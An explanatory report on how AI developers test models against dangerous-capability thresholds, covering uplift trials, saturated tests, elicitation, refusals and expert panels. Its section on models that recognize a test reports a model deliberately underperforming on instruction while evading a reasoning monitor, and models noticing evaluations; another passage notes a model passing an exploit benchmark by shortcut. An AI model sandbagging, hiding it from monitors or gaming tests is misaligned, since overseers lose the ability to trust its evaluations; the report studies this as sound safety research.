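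Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was below the 2.8 cut-off, but Anthropic concluded that the result was too close to rule out the need for stricter safeguards. If the ± 13 is a standard deviation and each group had nine people, the 95% confidence interval for the uplift runs from roughly 1.8 to 3.6, so the true value could easily have been above the cut-off. If the ± 13 is a standard error, the interval is even wider.

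The ratio is also hard to interpret because it compares marks on a rubric, and a plan with 63% of the marks does not have a 63% chance of working. Every plan in every group contained a critical error, so the uplift in plans without one was zero divided by zero.

Anthropic's other tests for the same threshold gave mixed results:

| Test | Cut-off for concern | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon-planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8×, significant risk from 5× | 2.53× |
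| Two long virology tasks | Ruled out below 50%, concern above 80% | 83% and 72% |
| VCT | Expert average, 22.1% | Above it, like the previous model |
| 33 questions on bioweapons | Matches or beats experts on more than 80% | Beat them on 17 of 33 |
| Designing DNA that evades safety screening | Complete success for at least one pathogen | None |
| Four sets of questions on laboratory biology | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

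The cut-off for VCT is the score of actual experts, so its meaning is clear, but nobody has shown that a model becomes dangerous when it matches virologists on this test. The 80% cut-off for the long tasks is a round number with no published rationale. Anthropic says it withholds some cut-offs and results because they are sensitive, so it may have better reasons than it has published. It also describes the aim of the biological tests as a "calibrated estimate of risk", but there are no outcomes to check the calibration against.

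### What later trials found

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) tabulates the human trials since 2023. Several of the earlier trials had 30 or fewer participants, and most found no significant uplift. Two larger studies appeared in February 2026, and their results support different conclusions.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use frontier large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The tasks used harmless materials and together modeled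 the process of building a virus from a known sequence. Participants got no protocols, were trained only in safety and in using LLMs, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

Four people with the models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without them (6.6%). With so few successes, the models' effect on completing the whole sequence is uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is 0.24 to 2.62. The models seemed to help with individual steps. In growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with a model and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

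Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with models scored higher than experts without them. The models often scored even higher on their own, which suggests that the novices' involvement lowered the scores.

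Both studies used models from around mid-2025, the generation of Claude Opus 4. The laboratory estimate and its whole interval lie below Anthropic's lower cut-off of 2.8, while the estimate for work on a computer is well above 2.8 and its interval extends past the upper cut-off of 5. The studies measured different outcomes, so the comparison is rough, but it shows how much the third inference matters. Two evaluators using the same threshold and cut-offs could choose different proxies, and one could then clear these models while the other raised concerns. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) similarly concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

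A laboratory trial is the better stand-in for an attacker who has to do the work by hand, but its main weakness is that it is slow. Hong and colleagues published six months after their trial ended, and by then Anthropic had moved on to Claude Opus 4.6. If a company waited for such a trial before each release, the results would always describe an older model.

Anthropic has kept its own trials short and changed how it scores them. The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists with PhD-level training wrote a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. The rubric had 18 points at which a mistake would guarantee failure. Anthropic would consider the result notable if the group using the model averaged fewer than 1.8 of these fatal mistakes. The 12 people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, and the best protocol had two. People with Claude Opus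 4.6 averaged 6.6, worse than the 5.6 in an earlier trial of the older Opus 4.5. The extra day given to the earlier group, which had four days instead of three, could explain the difference. So could chance, since each group had only about ten people.

Counting fatal mistakes is better than dividing rubric marks because it more closely reflects whether a plan would work. If mistakes occurred independently at each of the 18 points, about 15% of protocols would have none at an average of 1.8 mistakes, compared with less than 1% at an average of 4.3. Testing trained biologists is also cautious, because if they can't produce a working protocol with the model, people with only an undergraduate degree are unlikely to.

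The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a small trial with a different baseline. The trial compared novices using Reflection's Beam model with novices using Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to estimate Beam's marginal risk, the risk it adds to what other developers' models already pose. The result was not statistically significant. Even a clear finding of no difference would have shown only that Beam is no more helpful than Kimi K3, which might itself help novices much more than the internet does.

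### Why failing an easy test means more than passing it

Anthropic's 2025 system card distinguishes "rule-out" evaluations, which can show that a model is below a threshold, from "rule-in" evaluations, which can show that it has crossed one. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out evaluations because those are much easier to build.

Tests with cut-off scores can rule out a dangerous capability because some abilities are necessary for others. If nobody can guide a novice through making a virus without understanding basic laboratory protocols, a model that fails questions about those protocols can't guide the novice. A model that passes may still lack other abilities the job requires, so a pass doesn't show that it can guide the novice.

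Failing an easy test can tell evaluators much more than passing it. Suppose, for illustration, that evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a new model is above the threshold, and that 98% of models above the threshold would pass the test, as would 70% of models below it. If the new model fails, the chance that it is above the threshold drops from 20% to less than 2%. If it passes, the chance rises only to about 26%.

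Using a low score to rule out a capability assumes that the tested ability is necessary for it, with no tool or helper that could supply that ability instead, and that the score reflects the model's limits rather than poor prompting by the testers.

A test stops being useful once every new model passes it. If 98% of the models below the threshold also pass, a pass leaves the estimated chance that a model is above the threshold at 20%, where it started. Evaluators call such a test saturated. Some of the tests for Claude Opus 4 were already saturated. Anthropic used one programming task to check for an early warning sign of automated AI research, with a cut-off of success in 20% of attempts. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46, or 33%, and Anthropic said the task could no longer be used to rule anything out.

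A test can be called "saturated" because models score close to 100% or because they score above experts. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that AI systems were rapidly approaching perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests relevant to biological risk, but counted VCT as an exception. Anthropic called VCT saturated in May 2025 because even its previous model had beaten the experts. Both were right. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on VCT in September 2026, so the test can still show that one model is better than another, but not that any of them is below expert level.

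When models saturate a company's easy tests, the company can build harder ones, or it can stop trying to rule the danger out and apply the safeguards. Anthropic has done some of both. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, it said that it was difficult to be fully confident either way about the threshold for known weapons, and that it conservatively treated earlier, less capable models as having crossed it. It therefore applies the matching safeguards. Most of the effort has moved to the threshold for new weapons, which Anthropic still concludes the model does not reach.

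One of the harder tests there uses a beneficial task as the proxy. Teams of biologists and experts in using language models had 16 hours to devise a way to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two teams included plant-disease specialists, and three had only general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored marginally higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which teams had specialists. Because the threshold concerns replacing scarce specialists, this result is more relevant to it than any quiz score, although five teams is a very small sample.

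*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that the model probably does not reach the threshold for new chemical and biological (CB) weapons. It objects that the decision depends heavily on subjective judgments from perhaps fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic had introduced no new automated test for this threshold since 28 May 2026. Harder tests take longer to build and grade, so a company can run short of them just as its models become capable enough to require them.

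Saturation also creates pressure to change the cut-offs. In 2025, 80% on the long virology tasks was the level for ruling a model in. By April 2026, it was only a "benchmark of notable capability". The cut-off for designing DNA that evades screening has risen. In 2025, complete success with one pathogen was enough, provided the design evaded several screening methods. In September 2026, even "low concern" required success with all ten pathogens on at least one method. Mythos 5.1 succeeded with one of the ten, which may or may not have met the 2025 standard. Anthropic plans to drop this test because the automatic grading can pass designs that would not work and reject some that might. That is a good reason to distrust the scores, and it applies equally to the low scores that counted as reassuring in earlier years.

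### Warning margins

Testing takes weeks, and a model can improve with further training or better tools after the test. A company that wants its safeguards ready in time therefore has to set the cut-off score below the score it would expect from a dangerous model.

Under Anthropic's first policy, a model should reach a test's cut-off score while it is still a sixfold increase in effective compute short of the capability threshold. Effective compute expresses progress as an equivalent amount of training computation. If better methods make a model as good as one trained in the old way with four times the computation, its effective compute has gone up fourfold. If the company tests again after every fourfold increase, a model that only just misses the cut-off will still be a factor of 1.5 below the threshold at the next test.

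The arithmetic depends on predicting what a model with six times the effective compute could do. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that in one domain it had not designed its tests to establish the buffer. It could not make "confident buffer predictions" with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It judged the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

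Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required a comprehensive assessment once a model reached four times the effective compute of the last model assessed that way, or once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out capabilities had built up. The first policy had set the interval at three months, but Anthropic lengthened it to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. Staff also had to forecast informally whether scores would rise before the next round of testing. If a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than a fourfold increase in effective compute.

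A testing interval limits how far a model can move between tests, but the company still doesn't know how far away the threshold is. A fourfold increase that would be harmless if the danger were a hundredfold away would be reckless if it were only twofold away. Anthropic deserves credit for being honest about this, but its first policy had promised a margin that the company could not measure. According to the Mythos Preview card, the policy as rewritten in February 2026 also requires Anthropic to publish a discussion of how the risks have changed whenever a new model is "significantly more capable" than those in the last Risk Report.

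Google DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations" with "alert thresholds" set below its CCLs. These thresholds are meant to show when a model may reach a CCL before the company's next full assessment. Google's framework doesn't specify how far below the CCL an alert threshold should be, or a fixed interval between full assessments. The company does a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, and again for a later version if a substantial increase in capability could undermine the case that its risks are acceptable. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or adjust the alert thresholds.

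When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the CCL. If they judge it still distant and the risks acceptable, they may update the threshold. This is reasonable if the threshold was badly set, as first guesses often are. But the same rule would let a company raise the threshold each time a model reached it, and outsiders who don't know the old and new levels couldn't tell whether the company was correcting a mistake or avoiding the limit.

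### xAI's numerical limits

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, tried a more direct method. It announced in xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated August, that it would use quantitative thresholds, and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) from December sets two limits for releasing a model. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted" questions on an internal biology and chemistry test, and it must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public test that compares what a model says under pressure to lie with what it says when asked neutrally. xAI also named public tests of dangerous knowledge, including VCT, but gave no limits for them.

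Such rules are easy to check, and two evaluators with the same scores would reach the same verdict. But the first limit applies to how often the model refuses and the second to its tendency to lie, so neither is a capability threshold.

Cut-off scores are not limits on risk either, because models with the same score can pose very different risks. Suppose that a model answers exactly 1 in 20 restricted questions, and that an attacker can keep rewording a question, with an independent 5% chance of an answer each time. The chance of getting at least one answer is 64% after 20 attempts and 90% after 45. If the model instead refuses the same 95% of questions however they are worded, rewording doesn't help the attacker, and the risk depends on the answers to the other 5%. Those answers might be in any textbook, or one of them might be the last piece of information an attacker needs to build a weapon.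 The score also doesn't measure how many attackers there are.

*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, calls the limits "near-meaningless" as evidence of safety. It also discusses Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model whose MASK results, xAI wrote, did not pose serious concerns because few people would use it as a general assistant. The critique points out that the 1-in-2 limit made no exception for how a model would be used. xAI had therefore used its own discretion despite setting a precise limit.

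The current version of xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), effective from 30 June, no longer includes either limit. xAI says that it "may" use public and internal benchmarks and that its final decision reflects an overall judgment of all the evidence. It also commits to estimating the probability and severity of each harm and applying a margin of safety, but it publishes no figures for any of these.

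## Drawing out what the model can really do

A score below the cut-off is reassuring only if the testers got the model to do its best. A model that fails a task may lack the ability, or it may have refused, run out of time or lacked a tool that an attacker would have supplied. Elicitation is the effort to rule out these other explanations. OpenAI treats any one-time result as a lower bound on what a model can do, because someone may find a better elicitation method after release.

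A flawed test can also overstate ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known browser flaws into working attacks, but warns that the score may be inflated. In one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different published one and used that instead. The score is a lower bound on ability only if the model can't pass from memory or by a shortcut.

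### Removing refusals

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and an automatic grader marks a refusal as a wrong answer. How OpenAI treated refusals determined whether Astra reached the 80% cut-off on a test of 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how behind biological threats. Astra answered 38 questions correctly, refused or evaded 16 and got 6 wrong, for a score of 63%. When OpenAI counted refusals and evasive answers as correct, the score was 90%. SecureBio, which also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores, and its method would give 38 out of 44, or 86%.

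Counting refusals as successes is cautious, but the resulting score is uninformative if the model refuses most of the questions. A model that refused 85% of them would exceed the cut-off even if it answered none correctly.

Testers can avoid the problem by using a "helpful-only" version of the model, which rarely or never refuses. But that version may also differ in other ways. On a test of predicting how mutations change a human protein, Astra's helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the standard version scored 0.40, against a cut-off of 0.60. OpenAI reported the higher score, which is sensible because the aim is to find the most the model can do.

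### Prompts and repeated attempts

Two of the simplest techniques are chain-of-thought prompting, or telling the model to reason step by step before it answers, and best-of-N sampling, or collecting several answers and keeping the best. Each extra attempt raises the chance of at least one success, as it does for an attacker who keeps rewording a refused question.

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its compliance with the first version of its policy and found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N sampling or chain-of-thought prompting. It thought the risk of having substantially underestimated its models was low, and said it was now tracking such gaps systematically. Its account doesn't compare scores with and without the techniques, so outsiders can't check that judgment. The review also found that the latest round of testing had finished three days late,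 and that staff had used the extra time to improve their elicitation. Missing the deadline was probably the better choice, since testing on time with poor prompts would have satisfied the policy but given the company less information about the model.

Repeated attempts help most if the model can find out which ones worked. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested six models that could submit answers to the same question repeatedly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, resubmission raised the success rate by 25 percentage points when the models were told whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when they were not. Even the 9-point gain may be an overestimate, because a question counted as solved if any submission was correct, including one the model later changed.

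Someone writing malicious software can run it and see whether it works, while someone following a laboratory protocol may have to wait days or weeks to find out. A best-of-N score is therefore probably a better guide to what a hacker could get from a model than to what a novice biologist could.

### Tools and agent software

A model working on a long task runs inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and organizes its work. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on the same general-assistant tasks. The simplest alternated between reasoning and acting, another divided the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer, and the third made the model write a full plan before it started. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher with the best scaffold than with the worst, leaving out runs affected by a software fault. For GPT-5.5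 the difference was 6 points. The simplest scaffold also had a slightly different set of tools, which may explain part of the gap.

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results contradicted this. Pimpale and colleagues, whom Starace cites, reported an effect of about the same size in 2025, though their result is now mainly of historical interest. Better elicitation raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on a set of programming problems from 33% to 62%. The two studies used different tasks, so they don't show a trend, but they give no reason to expect the problem to disappear as models improve.

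METR's *Pre Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for company policies, recommends trying several scaffolds, training models to use tools, and reading transcripts to check for simple failures.

### Further training

Fine-tuning is additional training on examples of a particular kind of task. It can make a model better at that task, or undo its training to refuse. OpenAI gives it as an example of what testers should do if the company plans to release a model's weights, because anyone who downloads them can train the model further. If a model runs only on the company's servers, outsiders can fine-tune it only if the company offers that as a service. OpenAI's framework treats adding such a service later as a possible reason to test the model again.

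Theft complicates this distinction because a thief who copied a closed model's weights could fine-tune it as easily as someone who downloaded an open one. A company that takes theft seriously therefore has a reason to test fine-tuned versions of its closed models too.

### Time and computing power

Testers limit how long a model may work, usually by setting a maximum number of tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. McFadyen and colleagues raised the usual limits on five tests and measured the average gain across six models released between May 2025 and March 2026:

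| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Higher limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

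The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The small gain on TerminalBench is weak evidence of a plateau, because the limit rose by only about a third and all six models were still improving when they reached it. HealthBench is the clearest case of a plateau, since using more than 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference.

Performance on cyberattack tasks seems to be especially sensitive to the token limit. On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at 50 million tokens. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), where most of these researchers work, tested seven models on simulated attacks with up to 32 steps. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that each tenfold increase in computing power improved performance by a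 similar amount, with no plateau. But *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint testing exercise, found that a much larger limit brought one model only a negligible improvement on Cybench, another set of hacking tasks.

A low token limit can still show which of two models is better at hacking, but a capped score is poor evidence that either one is below a threshold. AISI keeps a cap of 2.5 million tokens on one set of cyber tests because, without it, models succeed too often for the institute to calculate the length of task they can handle. It acknowledges that the cap understates what models can do, and finds that recent models benefit disproportionately from higher limits, so a fixed cap is likely to understate ability more with each generation.

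### Probing by experts

Experts can find abilities that automated tests miss, and they can notice when a success means less than it seems. OpenAI had its own specialists supervise Astra as it looked for unknown flaws in widely used software. Astra had web access and could run up to 64 helper agents. It took 29 hours to break into a browser, so a one-day test would have recorded a failure. The experts then found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release, and Astra adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours.

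OpenAI did not let these experts offer ideas or steer the research, because its Critical level for cybersecurity concerns what a model can do without human help. Its High level for biology concerns the help a model gives people, so a tester who never guides the model in biology tests would probably underestimate the danger.

The security company Irregular also tested Astra and saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Its tests used different software and had no public internet access, so we can't attribute the difference in results to elicitation alone. But someone who saw only Irregular's results might reasonably have concluded that Astra was below Critical.

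### Testing the model and testing its safeguards

Companies use the term "red-teaming" for two different jobs. In capability red-teaming, experts try to find out what the model could help an attacker do without safeguards, so they should work with a version that doesn't refuse. In safeguard red-teaming, they try to get past the refusals and filters, so those have to be switched on.

Whether attackers get past a model's safeguards doesn't show how capable the model is. If a hundred attackers fail to get any help with a pathogen from the public version of a model, its safeguards look strong, but the model may still be able to help. If an attacker gets past every safeguard and receives useless instructions, the safeguards have failed, but the model may be well below the threshold. A company that wants to argue that its model doesn't need strong safeguards has to rely on capability red-teaming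 rather than on evidence that its safeguards work, because a thief with the weights could remove them.

OpenAI tests Astra's biological and cyber abilities separately from its resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. On OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak prompts, a higher score means the model refused more often. On the biology tests, refusals lower the raw score, and Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests. Successful safety training can therefore make a model look less capable than it is. SecureBio tested both helpful-only and safeguarded versions of Astra, so it could study both the model's abilities and its resistance to jailbreaks.

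### How hard an attacker would try

Companies can't try every prompt, tool and budget, so they need a rule for when to stop. Anthropic's first policy specified using 1% of compute for elicitation. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this with a requirement to match the efforts it expected from potential adversaries, explaining that specific methods can become outdated. Its current policy calls only for "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk. OpenAI still aims to approximate everything the adversary in its threat model could extract, using the highest settings and best scaffolds available.

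Matching the attacker is a better aim for testers than using a fixed share of computing power, because using 1% on bad prompts reveals little. But it is harder to verify than a percentage, because an auditor needs to know who the attacker is, how much they can spend and how long they will keep trying.

Suppose a million tokens cost $5. An attempt with 2.5 million tokens would cost $12.50, and one with 100 million would cost $500. A lone criminal could afford the $500 attempt, and a team with a million dollars could afford 2,000 of them, so a test capped at 2.5 million tokens would represent neither attacker. McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing with both high and low budgets to learn what well-funded attackers could achieve and what is within reach of everyone else.

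Attackers also have more time than testers, and will have better tools next year. OpenAI says it watches for new elicitation techniques and reassesses its evaluations as needed. Reassessment helps with a model on OpenAI's own servers, where the company can add safeguards later, but OpenAI can't recall weights it has already released.

For automated AI research, the company's own researchers are most likely to get the full ability out of a model. The natural standard there is the best use they could make of it, and the company should be well placed to find out what that is.

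### Models that recognize a test

All these methods assume that the model tries its best. A model might do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate wrong answers. The same monitor caught nearly 100% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging.

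Astra did this when instructed to, so the experiment shows that it can, not that it tends to. The result still weakens low scores as evidence, though not high ones. OpenAI concluded that Astra falls short of the Critical level in biology and the High level in self-improvement, and both conclusions depend partly on the model not having held back.

Sandbagging would matter most if models could tell when they were being tested. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception and sabotage, found that the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at one high setting and 51% at the highest, compared with 28% for the older GPT-5.5. Apollo therefore considers the low rates of misbehavior it saw weak evidence of how Astra would behave outside the tests. The true rate of recognition may be higher, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

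OpenAI's framework proposes responding to sandbagging with better elicitation or a conservative upper bound on the model's real score. The bound is easy to calculate for refusals, because testers can see them and count them as successes. Deliberately wrong answers are harder to handle because they look like honest mistakes, and counting every mistake as a success would give every model 100%.

### Signs of weak elicitation in a system card

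None of these signs proves that a model is more capable than its scores, but each is a reason to trust a low score less:

- The developer doesn't report which version of the model it tested or how often that version refused.
- It gives a single score at a single token limit, without saying whether performance was still rising. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve, along with the rules on repeated attempts and feedback.
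- It tried only one scaffold, or kept one that it had built for an older model.
- Nobody seems to have read the transcripts. Software faults can look like inability, and when Starace counted the affected runs as wrong answers, the 28-point gap for Opus 4.7 shrank to 14.
- A new model scores worse than its predecessor, or worse than guessing, and the developer doesn't explain why. On a test with one correct protein among five candidates, OpenAI reports 0% for Astra and 7.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although picking one at random would presumably be right about 20% of the time. The helpful-only version also scored 0%, so refusals are an unlikely cause. OpenAI is retiring the test.
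- The testers had only a few days. Apollo had three, and gave the limited time as one of its reasons for caution.
- The developer concludes that the model "cannot" do something without describing the attacker whose efforts its tests were supposed to match.

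## Gathering and expressing expert judgement

Determining whether a model has reached a threshold takes judgement as well as test scores. Before the tests, someone has to judge which threat models are plausible and where to set the cut-offs. Afterwards, someone has to interpret conflicting results, and someone has to decide whether to go ahead with the model.

### Who makes the decisions

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models and interprets the test results. After reading the Capabilities Report, the group can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for deeper research, such as a laboratory study. It may also ask independent specialists for their opinion of the evidence. The group's chair makes final decisions when needed.

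OpenAI's advisory group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to deploy the model and accept the residual risk. That person also appoints the group's chair and members to one-year terms, and can decide without the group's participation. The main check on this power is the board of directors, which may reverse a decision. To do this well, the board has to know when the advisers disagreed with the chief executive, but advisers who hope for reappointment may not want to emphasize their disagreement. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, though.

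At Anthropic, internal specialists assess the risks and draft the Risk Report, and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the models. Normally, Anthropic informs its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also oversees the company, only after both officers have approved the report. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the board and the trust must approve the report too. That exception is sensible, because a company under commercial pressure will find it easy to believe that its competitors are just as dangerous. Anthropic also shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, who can object if they think the reasoning is bad.

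Google DeepMind relies on committees. Under the February 2025 version of its framework, the plan for a model that had reached an alert threshold went to corporate governance bodies, such as the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. The framework did not specify which of them would make the final decision.

In all three companies, the people with the final say work for the developer. They may also have little time to study the evidence, so their decisions depend heavily on the staff who prepare it.

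### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which did much of this work. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the newspaper dated the change to the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. The newspaper also reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over responsibility for biology and cybersecurity.

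OpenAI denied the report. A spokesperson told Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing its own article. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

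The two accounts differ on whether a team still exists, but in both the work is divided by subject. Constantin thought the important change was that no single team had the whole picture any more. A biologist reporting to a biology lead may well analyse pathogens better, but somebody also has to notice if the biologists treat a 5% chance as alarming and the cybersecurity staff treat it as negligible. According to OpenAI's account, that would be the job of Jain or the Safety Advisory Group.

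### How to ask a group of experts

The ordinary way to get a group's opinion is to hold a meeting. Its weakness is that the first or most senior person to speak influences everyone else, and the group then mistakes its agreement for confirmation. Researchers have developed methods of structured elicitation to prevent this, starting with the Delphi method at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. A modern version called the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") works roughly as follows:

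1. The organizers write a question with a definite answer. "Is the model dangerous?" won't do. "By how many percentage points would the model raise novices' success rate in this laboratory task?" will.
2. Each expert answers privately, giving a range as well as a best estimate.
3. The organizers show everyone the answers without names, and the experts discuss why they differ. One may have imagined novices in a university laboratory and another novices in a garage.
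4. Each expert revises the estimate privately. Nobody has to agree with anyone.
5. The organizers combine the revised estimates and keep a record of the spread.

Private estimates matter because averaging cancels errors only if the experts make different ones. If *n* experts are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of *ρ*, their average estimate is as accurate as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent experts. Ten experts with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to only about 1.8 independent ones. The errors of colleagues who have read the same internal documents and often talk to each other could easily be that strongly correlated.

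The simplest way to combine the answers is to give every expert equal weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked on the risks of nuclear power and other technologies, proposed weighting experts by their performance instead. In his method, experts also answer a set of scored questions from their own field to which only the organizers know the answers. For each question, an expert gives three figures: a low one with a 5% chance that the truth is below it, a middle one that the truth is equally likely to be above or below, and a high one with a 5% chance that the truth is above it. Over 20 questions, a perfectly calibrated expert should expect one true answer below the low figure, nine between the low and middle, nine between the middle and high, and one above the high.

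The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, do at least as badly as the expert being scored. To calculate it, the organizers compare the observed shares *s* with the expected shares *p* (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%) using the formula 2*N* Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*), where *N* is the number of questions, and look the result up in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. They multiply this score by a measure of informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges, so that experts can't score well just by giving very wide ranges. Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off, here 0.05, get no weight.

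Suppose three experts have to estimate how likely it is that a model raises novices' success rate by more than five percentage points:

| Expert | Where the 20 true answers fell | Calibration | Informativeness | Weight | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 8, 9, 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 68% | 20% |
| B | 2, 7, 8, 3 | 0.27 | 1.5 | 32% | 50% |
| C | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 2.0 | 0 | 90% |

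Expert C gave the narrowest ranges, but eight of the 20 true answers fell outside them, when only two should have. The panel's estimate would be 53% with equal weights, but with Cooke's weights it is 0.68 × 20% + 0.32 × 50%, or about 30%.

Colson and Cooke tested the method in 2017 on 33 professional studies. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of them, but that test favored performance weights because it used the same questions that had set them. A fairer test used 80% of the scored questions to set the weights and the other 20% to judge the result. Performance weights then did better in 26 of the 33 studies on a combined measure of accuracy and informativeness. Their advantage came from narrower ranges, since equal weights were slightly better calibrated. A company that most wants to avoid overconfidence might therefore reasonably choose equal weights.

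The harder problem for AI is finding scored questions that are similar enough to the real one. An expert who can predict the results of laboratory trials has shown some skill relevant to the question in the table, but much less that is relevant to predicting how many terrorists will try to make a weapon. Neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's policy requires private estimates or scored questions. Both call for expert input but don't specify how to collect it, although the first four steps of the IDEA protocol would take a panel only a few days.

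### How expert forecasts have fared

The most relevant forecasts come from a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 "superforecasters" with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. The researchers then asked for conditional estimates, which give the risk if some other event occurs. If AI models came to match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the median expert thought the risk would be 1.5% a year, five times as high. With both safeguards on the models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, the estimate fell back to 0.4%.

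Most of the experts expected models to reach that level only after 2030. The researchers ran the comparison with SecureBio and found that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had already reached it. This was the only part of the forecast that anyone could check quickly, and most of the experts were wrong about it by at least five years.

This error doesn't refute the conditional estimate, because someone can misjudge when a capability will arrive and still be right about its effects. But the estimate is hard to confirm. Ten years without such an epidemic would have a 97% probability at the baseline rate and an 86% probability at the higher one, so observing such a decade would shift the odds between the two rates by only about 13%. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which novices with models of roughly o3's generation did no better on the core tasks, suggests that a high score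 on the virology test may matter less than the experts assumed.

Forecasters in the same institute's 2022 tournament had also underestimated AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and specialists an 8.6% chance, that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Across four questions about AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

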